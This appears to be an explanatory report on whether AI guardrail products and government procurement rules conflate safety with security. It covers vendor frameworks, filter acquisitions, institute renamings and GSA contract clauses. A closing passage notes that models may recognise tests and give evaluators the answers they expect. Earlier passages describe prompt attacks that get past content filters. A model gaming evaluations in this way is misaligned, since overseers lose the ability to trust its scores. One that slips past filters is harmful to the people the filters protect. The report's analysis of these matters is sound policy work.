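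These documents are about safety as AI researchers understand it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyberoperations, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. According to Hunter, Microsoft has also drafted a code of conduct that would require its in-house models to accept correction or shutdown. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a questionnaire published by the OECD, Amazon refers to its frontier framework, not its filter categories, when asked how it classifies AI risks.

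Amazon sells both kinds of protection and describes harm quite differently for each. The table compares its Frontier Model Safety Framework with its guardrail product.

| | Frontier framework | Guardrail product |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The most capable models that Amazon itself develops | Any model or text that the customer chooses to check |
| Main harms | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; AI research without human researchers | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct, prompt attacks, leaks of personal data, and topics or words the customer forbids |
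| What Amazon or the customer assesses | What a model is capable of | What a text says, and in newer checks what an agent does |
| Method | Benchmarks, attacks by experts, and trials of whether people do better with the model than without it | Classifiers, word lists, comparison with documents, logical rules |
| Result of crossing a threshold | No public release without adequate safeguards | The software blocks, masks or records the text |
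| Who decides | Amazon's senior leaders | The customer |

The frontier framework sets very high thresholds. For weapons, a model would have to help a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, and give more help than an internet search would. Amazon promises that if its safeguards can't adequately reduce such a risk, it won't release the model until it finds safeguards that can. The guardrail product has no equivalent commitment, so a bank can keep using a filter that misses half of all bad financial advice.

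However, content filtering appears in both columns. The framework's examples of protections include software called "Harmful Content Guardrails", which checks inputs and outputs while the model runs. Amazon calls it "a first and last line of defense". The same kind of tool that blocks insults is therefore also meant to help stop people from getting instructions for building a bomb.

Amazon doesn't treat filtering as sufficient for the models it builds itself, even for the worst harms. It lists four other protections alongside filtering: removing dangerous material from training data, training the model towards the desired behaviour, making it resistant to malicious retraining by customers, and responding to incidents. It also lists measures against theft of the model.

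Amazon's customers benefit from all that work if they rent one of its own models, but they can't adjust it. AWS gives them the guardrail product to adjust instead. If they rent another company's model through Amazon, the framework doesn't apply, and they depend on whatever that company has done. The narrowing claim is most plausible for these customers, because an engineer at the bank may never read a frontier safety framework but will spend hours with the filter settings.

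Biased hiring, wrong polling hours and bad pension advice are too ordinary for Amazon's frontier framework to cover, and a content filter won't catch them because the wording is inoffensive. Amazon says the framework complements its wider work on the eight dimensions of responsible AI, which is where such harms belong. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) similarly notes that a "broader set of risks" falls under the company's general AI governance. Both vendors therefore recognize these harms, but their frontier frameworks' thresholds for holding back a model don't cover them.

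### The AWS chief executive on brakes and boxes

On November 23, 2026, AWS CEO Matt Garman published a blog post that described safety in terms that had little to do with content. He argued that AI companies should rely on good engineering and not on a "kill switch" that shuts a system down in an emergency. He drew a comparison with a car, whose brakes, steering and suspension "are engineered to work together", with the emergency brake only as a last resort (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*). Garman also wrote that an agent should have no more permissions than the person operating it, and often far fewer. He said developers should test their controls under stress and monitor their models continuously, and might sometimes have to halt work on new models.

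Much of this resembles Leveson's approach, in that it treats safety as a property of the whole system and puts limits on what an agent can do ahead of judgments about what it writes. Amazon had already called for more thorough testing in September, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). Garman is a counterexample to the claim that cloud vendors' leaders equate safety with content filtering.

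But Garman leaves out much of what AI researchers mean by the word. He wants systems in which "outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them". On this view, it matters little whether a model's goals match its users' intentions, as long as the surrounding controls hold. Brooker (2026), an Amazon engineer, made a similar argument that January in a personal blog post, *Agent Safety is a Box*. The post starts from the fact that agents usually achieve their goals through side effects, such as changes to other systems, and recommends keeping "a lid on it".

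A box works well in the case of the deleted database because the agent can do its job without the power to delete live data. It works less well for the pension chatbot, because the harm comes from the answer itself and the chatbot is useless unless its answers reach users.

At AWS's annual conference the week after the blog post, Garman offered an even more specific test. He said trust in agents "comes down to one thing", which is whether a customer can confidently let them do complex work on their own (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). To show why customers hesitate, he said that a 0.1% error rate per step leaves about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 steps. The exact figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or nearly 37%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any error ruins the job, which is too pessimistic for agents that can notice and correct their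 mistakes.

AWS launched Greenlight that same week, so Garman's definition of trust closely matched a product AWS wanted to sell. The definition also reflects the customer's point of view. Pogorelec reports that Delta Air Lines plans to use Greenlight to verify that its agents follow the airline's policies. Software like this can show that an agent did what the company wanted, but the people the agent affects may have reason to object to the policy itself. If an employer's policy is to prefer applicants without career gaps, a hiring agent could follow it through 1,000 steps without an error, never exceed a recruiter's permissions, and still reject more women than men because more women have taken time off to raise children.

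## Whether guardrail products conflate safety with security

Under one definition in computer science, a hiring agent is secure if it never departs from its employer's policy, regardless of how that policy affects applicants. Few people would call the agent safe for that reason alone. Testing whether guardrail products conflate safety with security requires a way to distinguish them. There are at least two ways, and they can classify the same filter differently.

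### Accidents and adversaries

People usually distinguish safety from security by whether the harm is intended. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm, and AI security as its resilience against deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

They explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line might garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if he gets a different result, he knows that something has changed. This doesn't stop Eve, who alters the message on purpose and attaches a matching checksum. To catch Eve, Alice needs a code that nobody can calculate without a secret key that only she and Bob have.

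A content filter that catches ordinary abuse but misses deliberately reworded abuse has the same weakness as a checksum, which detects accidental data corruption but can miss deliberate tampering. A bank therefore needs separate evidence of how a product performs with honest customers and with attackers, even if it buys one product to deal with both.

### Singhal's three contrasts

Intent doesn't settle who decides how much harm is acceptable. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, November 2026) draws three contrasts that address this, starting from older definitions of security. The political scientist Arnold Wolfers wrote in 1952 that security is objectively the absence of threats to things people value and subjectively the absence of fear for those things. People can therefore feel secure when they aren't.

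Computer scientists often use a narrower definition. The owner of a system writes a policy that divides the system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones. A breach is any entry into an unauthorised state, and a security mechanism is whatever enforces the policy. Singhal compares this with the engineers' idea of safety as freedom from intolerable risk:

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
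| Whose standard applies | The risk that society will tolerate | A policy written by the system's owner |
| What is in scope | The whole system, including its users and their foreseeable misuse | The boundary that the policy draws, often around one component |
| When the work can stop | When the remaining risk is tolerable, subject to review | Never, against an adversary who adapts, though the owner can choose what to accept |

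One of Singhal's examples is a gun locked in a box that only its owner can open. The gun is secure, but other people's safety depends on the laws, training and habits that govern the owner.

Singhal criticizes developers' frontier safety frameworks and the laws that build on them, such as California's, which requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. Under both, the developer chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. Singhal therefore classes the frameworks as security, while accepting that security measures can make people safer. The paper is not about guardrail products, and its argument applies to them only partly.

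The contrast between an owner's policy and a public standard fits the products well. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* invites customers to tune Google's filters to their own "risk tolerance", but the people who lose money to bad pension advice are the bank's own customers, who have no access to the settings. Still, an owner's policy can enforce a public standard, as when the bank copies a legal ban on unlicensed investment advice into its list of forbidden topics.

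A content filter at the edge of a single model matches the scope of security as Singhal describes it. Checks on an agent's tool calls cover more of the system, but not the people around it. Singhal also concedes that engineers can build security across a whole system, so wider scope alone doesn't make a guardrail a safety measure.

A guardrail product's prompt attack filter needs continual work because attackers keep inventing new wordings, but work on a filter for the model's own unprovoked insults could reach a stopping point. A bank might decide that one rude reply in 100,000 is tolerable, and stop once it measures a rate that low. The products' thresholds don't set such a target, so the bank has to set its own.

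Singhal's contrasts and the test of intent can also give different results. If the chatbot insults a customer without provocation and a filter blocks the reply, the case counts as safety under the test of intent, because nobody attacked anything. Under Singhal's contrasts it is closer to security, because the filter enforced a list of categories at the boundary of one component.

The critics' complaint depends on how they distinguish safety from security. If the test is intent, they can object that vendors combine two kinds of protection in one product. Singhal's contrasts support a more serious complaint, that vendors are selling security under the name of safety, but this is harder to make against Google, which mostly calls its product security.

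### Four failures

If a thief gets a bank's chatbot to ignore its instructions and list account numbers, that is a security failure by both tests. Suppose instead that an employee asks the bank's internal assistant an innocent question, and the answer includes a colleague's salary. Judged by intent, this is a safety failure because nobody attacked the system, but confidential data leaked in both cases. Google advertises protection against deliberate attacks and against assistants "inadvertently surfacing confidential information". A filter for personal data treats the two leaks alike because it examines the text and can't detect motive.

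A wrong drug dose is easier to classify. Suppose a parent asks a pharmacy's chatbot how much medicine to give a child, and the chatbot gives the adult dose. Lin and colleagues use incorrect medical advice, caused by gaps in a model's training data, as an example of a safety problem. The child would be in danger even if every defence against attackers worked perfectly. Checking the answer against source documents might catch the error if the pharmacy had supplied documents with the right dose.

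Lin and colleagues also mention medical systems that are secure against data breaches but unsafe because of bias. A hospital might encrypt its records and keep out every intruder while its diagnostic software misses a disease more often in women than in men. The software never enters an unauthorised state, since it is meant to produce diagnoses. Unlike most job rejections, a missed diagnosis can injure someone, so this kind of discrimination counts as harm even under the engineers' strict definition.

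The hardest case to classify is a user who asks for instructions for making a chemical weapon. The user's harmful intent suggests a security problem, but Lin and colleagues define security as resilience against attacks on the AI system, and someone who asks plainly and gets an answer hasn't attacked the system. Their summary of chatbot risks could support either classification, since it lists "avoiding generation of inherently harmful instructions" under safety and deliberate misuse to produce disinformation or malicious code under security.

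Engineers can't treat a request for weapon instructions as outside the scope of safety just because the user has bad intentions. The international guide that defines safety expects designers to anticipate "reasonably foreseeable misuse", as Singhal points out, and it is easy to foresee that somebody will ask a chatbot how to make a weapon. If the model refuses and the user gets past the refusal with a prompt attack, there are two failures: the attack defeats the protection, and dangerous instructions reach someone who wants to use them.

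| Failure | By intent | By Singhal's contrasts | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief tricks a chatbot into leaking data | Security | Security | A prompt attack filter or a personal data filter |
| An honest user gets a wrong drug dose | Safety | Safety | Comparison with documents that contain the right dose |
| A well-protected system discriminates | Safety | Safety | Comparison of results between groups, which these filters don't make |
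| A user gets weapon instructions | Either | Foreseeable misuse belongs to safety; the rule against answering works like security | A content filter, plus a prompt attack filter if the user tries a trick |

Misuse is therefore a matter of both safety and security, so some overlap in vendors' menus is unavoidable. This overlap supports the conflation claim only if it changes how people specify, measure or judge the two.

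### Google's menu and its place in the catalogue

Nvidia gave safety and security separate headings in 2023, but Amazon and Microsoft now offer checks for both in a single guardrail. Google does the same with Model Armor, where a customer can set up the content and attack filters in a single template, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. Google also suggests using the product to stop a support chatbot from discussing competitors, which is unrelated to safety or security.

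Google classes Model Armor as a security product and calls it "runtime security". Customers can buy it separately or get it with a subscription to Security Command Center, Google's service for managing cloud security. Google also presented it at a security conference (Google Cloud, *Announcing new capabilities for enabling defenders and securing AI innovation*, 2025). In a summary for executives, Google Cloud lists "harmful content generation" with prompt injection and data leaks as threats that traditional security can't stop, which groups a model's unprovoked abuse of a customer with a criminal's attack.

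But Google does distinguish safety from security in its advice on settings. It recommends separate templates for users' prompts and the model's answers, because the two have "different risk profiles and objectives". For a first deployment, it suggests High for hate speech and harassment and Medium for prompt attacks. High flags only near-certain violations, so the attack filter is the stricter of the two. Google says the strictest setting may suit prompt attacks, where a miss could do serious damage, but advises against it for general content because it would block too many harmless messages.

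The distinction between safety and security is less clear in testing. Google tells customers to test their filters on "a representative dataset" of good and bad prompts and answers. This works well for predicting how the filters will handle ordinary use, but an attacker looks for wordings that aren't in the dataset. Google also suggests logging traffic to spot new kinds of prompt injection, but this helps only if somebody reads the logs and recognises an attack that the filter may have missed.

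### Security companies buy guardrail firms

Other guardrail products have reached security departments through acquisitions. On September 16, 2025, the cybersecurity company Check Point (2025) announced an agreement to buy Lakera, a Swiss startup, and promised customers "a full end-to-end AI security stack". Ynet's *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* describes the price as an estimate and lists similar earlier purchases of Aim by Cato Networks, Prompt Security by SentinelOne, and Apex by Tenable. On September 29, F5, which sells products for running and protecting web applications, announced that it had completed its purchase of CalypsoAI.

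The companies that bought these products kept or adopted the vendors' word "guardrails." Lakera Guard is now Check Point AI Guardrails, and CalypsoAI's product is F5 AI Guardrails, according to Agent Security Index's directory *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*. On November 20, 2026, the directory listed 17 tools, including Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's, and marked six as acquired or owned by a larger company. Cloudflare and Fortinet, which sell network security, offer their own guardrail tools. The directory is for people shopping for security, so it would probably leave out a tool that only corrected a chatbot's mistakes.

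One exception to the pattern is Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers and announced on September 8, 2026, that it was buying Guardrails AI. Law firms have reason to check a model's answers even when nobody is attacking the model.

The acquisitions are weak evidence that anyone's idea of safety has changed. Check Point, itself a security company, described Lakera as a security platform when it bought it. CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera* presents the deal as part of an effort by established security firms to add AI protection to what they sell. The acquisitions would matter more if they changed who chooses the guardrail at a customer's company. A head of security at the pharmacy might judge a guardrail by the attacks it stops and never ask about children's doses, but news reports about the deals don't show whether this happens.

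### Confusion or convenience

There are good practical reasons to sell safety and security checks together. Both have to read the same text at the same moment, so a single product can reduce delay, programming and paperwork. In Google's launch announcement, which the technology reseller WWT republished, a customer says it chose Model Armor partly for "a unified security posture" that let its staff find and respond to weaknesses without disturbing the developers. This customer wanted convenience, and nothing in the remark suggests that it confused a rude answer with a security breach.

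Attackers also combine safety and security harms. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who uses a prompt attack to get past a content filter while stealing a company's training data. They argue that a company needs one framework for both kinds of harm, because existing lists of AI threats each cover only part of the problem. Their comparison of frameworks is not independent, since Cisco is assessing its own. It credits Cisco's framework with full coverage on all seven of their criteria and no rival with full coverage of content safety.

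The framework defines security and safety separately. Security means protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, loss of service and tampering, and keeping them accountable. Safety means helping to ensure that they behave "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values". But Cisco then turns safety into a list of 25 kinds of harmful content. The list leaves out the biased hospital software, which produces no harmful text, even though its unfair behaviour makes it a safety problem under Cisco's own definition.

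Cisco also puts all 25 categories under one of its 19 "objectives", which it defines as the goals of attackers. Hallucinations are among the 25, so the framework classifies even errors that no attacker caused as an attacker's goal. Chang and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that harmful outputs can occur without an attack, but they shorten the framework's name to "AI Security Framework", leaving out safety.

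The "Unauthorized Medical Advice" category is listed under safety but concerns security in Singhal's sense. Its name refers to whether the chatbot had permission to give advice, while the parent needs to know whether the dose is right. A filter built for this category might block correct and incorrect doses alike, or allow both if the pharmacy had authorised its chatbot to discuss medicines.

Such a classification could affect how companies test their systems. Cisco recommends checking whether various jailbreaks can produce each type of harmful content. That is a sensible security test, but a company that ran no other tests would not learn how its chatbot responds to users who aren't attempting a jailbreak, such as someone asking about a drug dose.

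In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, accuse AI companies of a different confusion, which they call "safety revisionism": borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering without its methods or its limits on acceptable risk. They fear that officials will approve systems with only "a veneer of safety". One example is "red-teaming", which in cybersecurity means staging an attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. AI developers use the term for prompting a model until it produces something harmful. Khlaaf and Myers West think this can't establish that a system is safe, because it leaves out the setting in which people will use the system.

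They write about AI laboratories and military systems, not guardrail products, but their account of safety engineering gives a useful comparison. Engineers often assign a protective function one of four standard reliability levels, depending on how much it has to reduce a risk. The function may fail in 1% to 10% of the cases where it is needed at the least demanding level, and in 0.001% to 0.01% at the most demanding. AWS reported a recall of just over 78% for its Standard tier. If every harmful message counts as a case where the filter is needed, the filter fails almost 22% of the time, which is too often to meet even the least demanding level.

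This comparison is rough, because the levels apply to a particular hazard in a particular system, and an insult filter doesn't need to be as reliable as a reactor's emergency shutdown. But an engineer who called the filter a safety measure would first have to state which harm it prevents and how often it may fail. AWS's published figures don't include such a target.

Khlaaf and Myers West also warn against putting security threats ahead of safety hazards, because a failure in one can cause a failure in the other. Cisco gives a similar reason for combining the two. Both agree that companies should consider attacks and accidents together, but Khlaaf and Myers West want "safety" to keep its demanding meaning.

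Lin and colleagues propose defining safety and security separately but managing them together, since neither kind of protection can make up for a weakness in the other. They also point out that the two can conflict, because training a model to withstand attacks may make it less accurate or less fair to ordinary users. The pharmacy would miss this if it used a single score for "safety and security", since the score could rise while the chatbot's answers to parents got worse.

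Vendors seem to combine safety and security checks in one product mostly for convenience. Google lets customers set attack and content filters differently, and advises them to. Cisco's framework is better evidence that the two are being conflated, because it classifies ordinary mistakes as attackers' goals and recommends tests based on that classification. But it is only one company's framework, and a customer who read its definitions carefully would see that they distinguish safety from security.

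### Two governments drop "safety"

Governments were changing their vocabulary over the same period. On February 14, 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". That remit clearly includes the user who wants a weapon, appears to exclude the discriminating hospital, and doesn't mention the parent who gets a wrong dose.

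Singhal cites the renaming as an explicit shift from safety to security. But the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised that the institute's work "won't change", and told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A new team for research on criminal misuse suggests that something did change. The institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its subject more broadly than its name implies, as "the risks posed by advanced AI" (UK government's *AI Security Institute*).

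On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that drops "safety" without adding "security". Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

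As with guardrail products, these changes gave deliberate threats more prominence and some ordinary harms less. The obvious cause was politics. Days before the British announcement, Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Axios (2025) reported the remark alongside the plan to rename the British institute. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) interpreted the British change as an attempt to align with American policy.

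Vendors had publicly supported the old American name. In October 2024, ITI, a technology trade association, and ARI, an advocacy group, led a letter asking Congress to give the "U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" a basis in law (ITI and ARI, 2024). Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft signed the letter, as did the security companies Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, and it contained no objection to the name.

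The best evidence of influence concerns what the American institute does. In March 2025, OpenAI suggested that the government "reimagine" the institute as a "single, efficient 'front door'" for companies (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025, *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*). Less than three months later, the Commerce Department described the new centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. The resemblance is close, but companies would welcome a single contact whatever the institute was called, and officials could have thought of it themselves. OpenAI is also more a model developer than a cloud vendor, and its proposal came too late to affect the British decision.

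A day after OpenAI's submission, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, described itself to the White House as dedicated to "the secure development and deployment of frontier AI systems". The administration had already made clear that it disliked the term "safety", so the companies may have been following the government's language.

In Britain, the evidence shows that technology companies had access to the government, but not that they influenced the AI body's new name. Soon after taking office, Kyle reassured executives at Google, Microsoft and other companies about a planned AI bill, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, but it was about public services and economic growth. In SC Media UK, an executive at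 the software company Elastic welcomed the word "security", but only after the government had chosen it.

Vendors may have done more to keep the American institute open than to change its name. When the Commerce Department announced the new centre, ARI credited the survival of its core mission to support from lawmakers, the public and industry groups (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). ARI had helped lead the campaign, so it had an interest in believing the letter had worked.

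## Guardrails in purchasing rules and contracts

Since October 19, 2026, companies that sell language models to the American government through the General Services Administration (GSA) have had to report changes that weaken the models' "safety guardrails". GSA negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy from. Its AI clause is a better test of the claim about vendors' influence than a renamed institute is, because sellers have to act on the term "safety guardrails", and outsiders can see some of what the sellers asked for in the comments on GSA's two public drafts.

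### The March draft

On March 6, 2026, GSA issued the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) for a set of pre-negotiated contracts called the Multiple Award Schedule. The draft gave the government a licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also said the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or of the company behind the AI. It stated that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds.

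Suppose an analyst at a federal agency asks a chatbot to summarise 500 threatening messages sent to judges. The chatbot could refuse for several reasons, and the draft treated them differently.

| Why the chatbot refuses | Effect of the March draft |
|---|---|
| The agency set up a guardrail that forbids the subject | None, because the policy is the agency's own |
| A law forbids the answer | None, because the vendor has no discretion |
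| The vendor's own content filter blocks violent text | The vendor would have to lift the block |
| Training has made the model refuse | Barred on its face, but the vendor need not retrain the model |

The ban therefore most affected safeguards that a vendor can change without retraining, such as content filters. An agency could even have argued that Microsoft's rule requiring approval to switch off its harm filters was itself a discretionary policy.

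A later paragraph gave the contractor seven days to report any service change it identified that "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints impacting lawful usage". The report had to describe the change, its purpose, how the company had evaluated it, and any trade-offs. This is the only place where the draft uses the word "guardrails", which GSA did not include among the dozen terms it defined.

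The rule covered any "AI service change", which would include both a vendor loosening a filter and a new version of a model trained to refuse less. It would hardly cover a company's rules for its own staff. A vendor's usage policy is a doubtful case, since it restricts the customer and not the AI. So the draft's "guardrails" probably meant both guardrail products and trained refusals, without distinguishing between them.

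The words "impacting lawful usage" can be read in two ways. GSA may have wanted notice of lost protections that would affect its work. Or the phrase may describe guardrails that impede lawful usage, in which case an agency would learn from the notice that an obstacle had been removed.

The two rules were compatible, because a vendor could switch off its violence filter for the analyst, as the first required, and then report the weaker protection under the second. But the same filter would have counted as a "discretionary policy" under the first rule, when it hindered an official, and as a "safety guardrail" under the second, when someone weakened it.

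The draft came closest to describing a guardrail product in a paragraph that doesn't use the word "guardrail". It required contractors that had suitable tools to give the government "automated detection mechanisms" to keep personal data out of the AI system. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell such filters, so the paragraph describes guardrails in the product sense. It is still weak evidence of vendor influence, because any official responsible for privacy might ask for the same thing, and contractors without the tools did not have to acquire them.

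### "All lawful purposes"

The refusal ban resembled a demand that the Pentagon made of Anthropic around the same time. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, a law firm's note, discusses the draft in light of that dispute. The Defense Department reportedly gave Anthropic an ultimatum to allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic kept its two limits, on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon imposed the supply-chain designations that have since divided the courts.

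The Pentagon holds that the law sets the limits on military use and that a supplier may not add its own. The practical argument for this is that a commander who relies on a model must not discover during an operation that the seller forbids the task. Anthropic holds that a developer may withhold its product from some legal uses. The case for that is strongest where the law is out of date, for example because legislators wrote it before software could read millions of messages cheaply.

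Press reports called Anthropic's two limits "guardrails", but a content filter could not enforce either of them. Suppose an official asks a model to match names across two lists of phone records. This is ordinary police work if the lists concern one suspect and the official has a warrant, but it may be mass surveillance if they cover everyone in a city. The request could be worded the same way in both cases, and nothing in it is hateful or violent. Anthropic's weapons limit depends on whether a person decides to fire. The model's output might be a set of coordinates and a confidence score, which would look the same whether an officer reviewed it or a missile acted on it.

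Newer checks on agents' actions would help more, because they could deny a model access to the tool that fires the weapon. But the customer, in this case the Pentagon, writes the rules for those checks. A guardrail product enforces the buyer's policy on the AI, but Anthropic wanted to enforce its own policy on the buyer. It could try to do that through its contract, by monitoring how the customer uses the model, or by refusing to supply the model.

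The similar wording doesn't prove that the dispute shaped GSA's draft. The law firm Alston & Bird dates the first version to January, and the text is dated February 2026, so GSA may have written the licence before the dispute peaked.

### The June draft

On June 17, GSA published a second version, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), in the government's official journal and invited comments until August 3. This version dropped the ban on refusals and the licence for any lawful purpose. The new licence covered only the purposes in each contract and the features that the vendor sold commercially.

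Removing the refusal ban probably left vendors free to keep their usage policies. The clause still overrode any conflicting terms in a contractor's own agreements, but it now contained less that a usage policy could conflict with.

GSA kept the seven-day notice but removed the phrase "impacting lawful usage", so a contractor had to report a change that "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" whether or not it affected the agency's work. The new wording settles the ambiguity in the March draft because it implies that guardrails are worth keeping.

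The rule on unbiased output became stricter in June, requiring contractors to "ensure" that the AI was truthful and politically neutral, where the March version had required them to "make commercial efforts to ensure" it. GSA also dropped "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as its example of an ideological dogma and listed ways a contractor might introduce bias, such as the choice of training data and the standing instructions given to a model.

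A vendor's safeguards could still lead to a breach of this rule. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, the lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) advised contractors to discuss "built-in content-moderation policies and safety guardrails" with their AI suppliers, and suggested keeping a record of cases where a model declined a question relevant to government work. An agency might take a refusal to discuss a sensitive subject as evidence of bias, even though the June draft did not ban refusals. Yet the same clause required a report if anyone weakened the guardrails.

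The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group of government contractors, thought the standard impossible to meet because no current model can guarantee truthful answers (*Comments on Proposed GSA Clause*, 2026). A contractor's model that answered 990 of 1,000 factual questions correctly would still break a rule that it "must be truthful".

The coalition also objected to the guardrail notice because most of its members' contracts involve somebody else's model, and a contractor that rents a model can't see when the developer changes it. AWS's automatic updates to its classifiers show that this problem is real. But the seven-day deadline starts only when the contractor identifies the change. A contractor that never tests its system would have nothing to report, so the rule puts the most work on the companies that test most thoroughly.

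### Who changed the clause

GSA finished the clause at the end of September and made it mandatory for new contracts from October 19, with formal rulemaking still to follow. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported that the clause included changes some industry groups had asked for. The table shows how the main duties developed.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
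|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A contractor supplies AI or uses it on the contract | A language model processes government data, with an exception for common products such as word processors | The government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature, including document tools |
| Truth and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure both | "Ensure" both | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy and objectivity |
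| Notice of weaker guardrails | Seven days, if "impacting lawful usage" | Seven days | Seven days, for a "material change" |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's share of the cost of shutting a system down after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, without a cap | A cap that the contracting officer sets | At most 25% of the affected order |

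Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, counted more than 75 comments over the summer. Some match the final text closely enough to show their influence. At GSA's listening session in July, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, proposed three criteria for deciding which records about the government's use of AI need protection. They were whether the information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could infer this from several records together. GSA's final definition of "government usage context" uses nearly the same criteria.

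Nvidia wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final clause resembles that position, passing duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, though speakers at the July session had made the same point, according to Alston & Bird. Nvidia, Microsoft and the data company Palantir also objected to the treatment of open-source AI and the unbiased AI principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA made some concessions on both.

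None of this concerns the meaning of "guardrail". The March draft used the word before the public comments came in, and GSA kept it over the objections of companies that wanted a weaker notice or none. At the July session, commenters called the seven-day deadline "commercially impracticable". The final version adds the word "material", which narrows the duty and may be a concession to them, but it doesn't bring the meaning of "guardrail" any closer to the vendors' definition.

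By the report's three tests, the clause uses the vendors' word, gives it a meaning that includes their products but is broader, and has no documented link to a vendor's text on that point. Vendors might have suggested the phrase privately before March. On the public record, sellers influenced the clause's rules on data, open-source models and liability much more than its idea of safety.

Reactions to the final clause were mostly about politics. Tillipman's response to the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" was "Hallelujah", which became the title of Will (2026). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was less satisfied, because the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that people could interpret very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an administration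 could still stretch the duty of objectivity to pressure a vendor, though less easily than under the earlier drafts.

### What a supplier has to show

Some purchasing rules require a product to have a certain function, and others require evidence about results. Canada's cloud guardrails are mostly of the first kind, since an official can check whether a department has configured its account correctly. A rule that a chatbot must give accurate answers is of the second kind, because no setting can prove that the chatbot complies. GSA's drafts and final clause contain both kinds, along with rules about effort and disclosure that fall somewhere in between.

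| Requirement | What the supplier must show | Would a content filter be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on personal data (March) | Detection tools, if it has them | A personal data filter would |
| A trace of the AI's work (March) | Summaries of the steps between question and answer, with sources | No |
| Notice of weaker guardrails (all versions) | What changed, why, and how the company evaluated it | No, though a change to a filter may trigger the notice |
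| Truthful answers (June) | Truthful answers, every time | No |
| Reasonable efforts on accuracy (final) | Evidence of its design, training and settings | No |
| The government's own tests (all versions) | Whatever results the model produces | No |

The March draft came close to requiring a content filter in one other place. Contractors had to improve their "detection and mitigation" of problems including systems that generate "illegal or prohibited content". A filter would help with that, but GSA asked for regular evaluation of outputs "against verified factual sources", which tests accuracy.

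The last row of the table is the most demanding. In the March draft, GSA reserved the right to test the AI "as deployed and configured for government users", using its own questions, for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors. Such tests measure the output of the whole application, regardless of which safeguard produced it. If a filter wrongly blocked the analyst's question about threats to judges, a good test would reveal the failure that a checklist would miss by confirming only that the filter was on.

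GSA didn't have to reveal the questions or methods it used in these tests, and the June draft required it to do so only when it punished a contractor for bias. Secret questions are harder to cheat on, but suppliers can't tell in advance what counts as passing. Commenters at the listening session complained of missing benchmarks and metrics. A deeper problem, raised in one comment, is that models may recognise a test and give the answers evaluators expect, so a good score would not predict how they behave in daily use.

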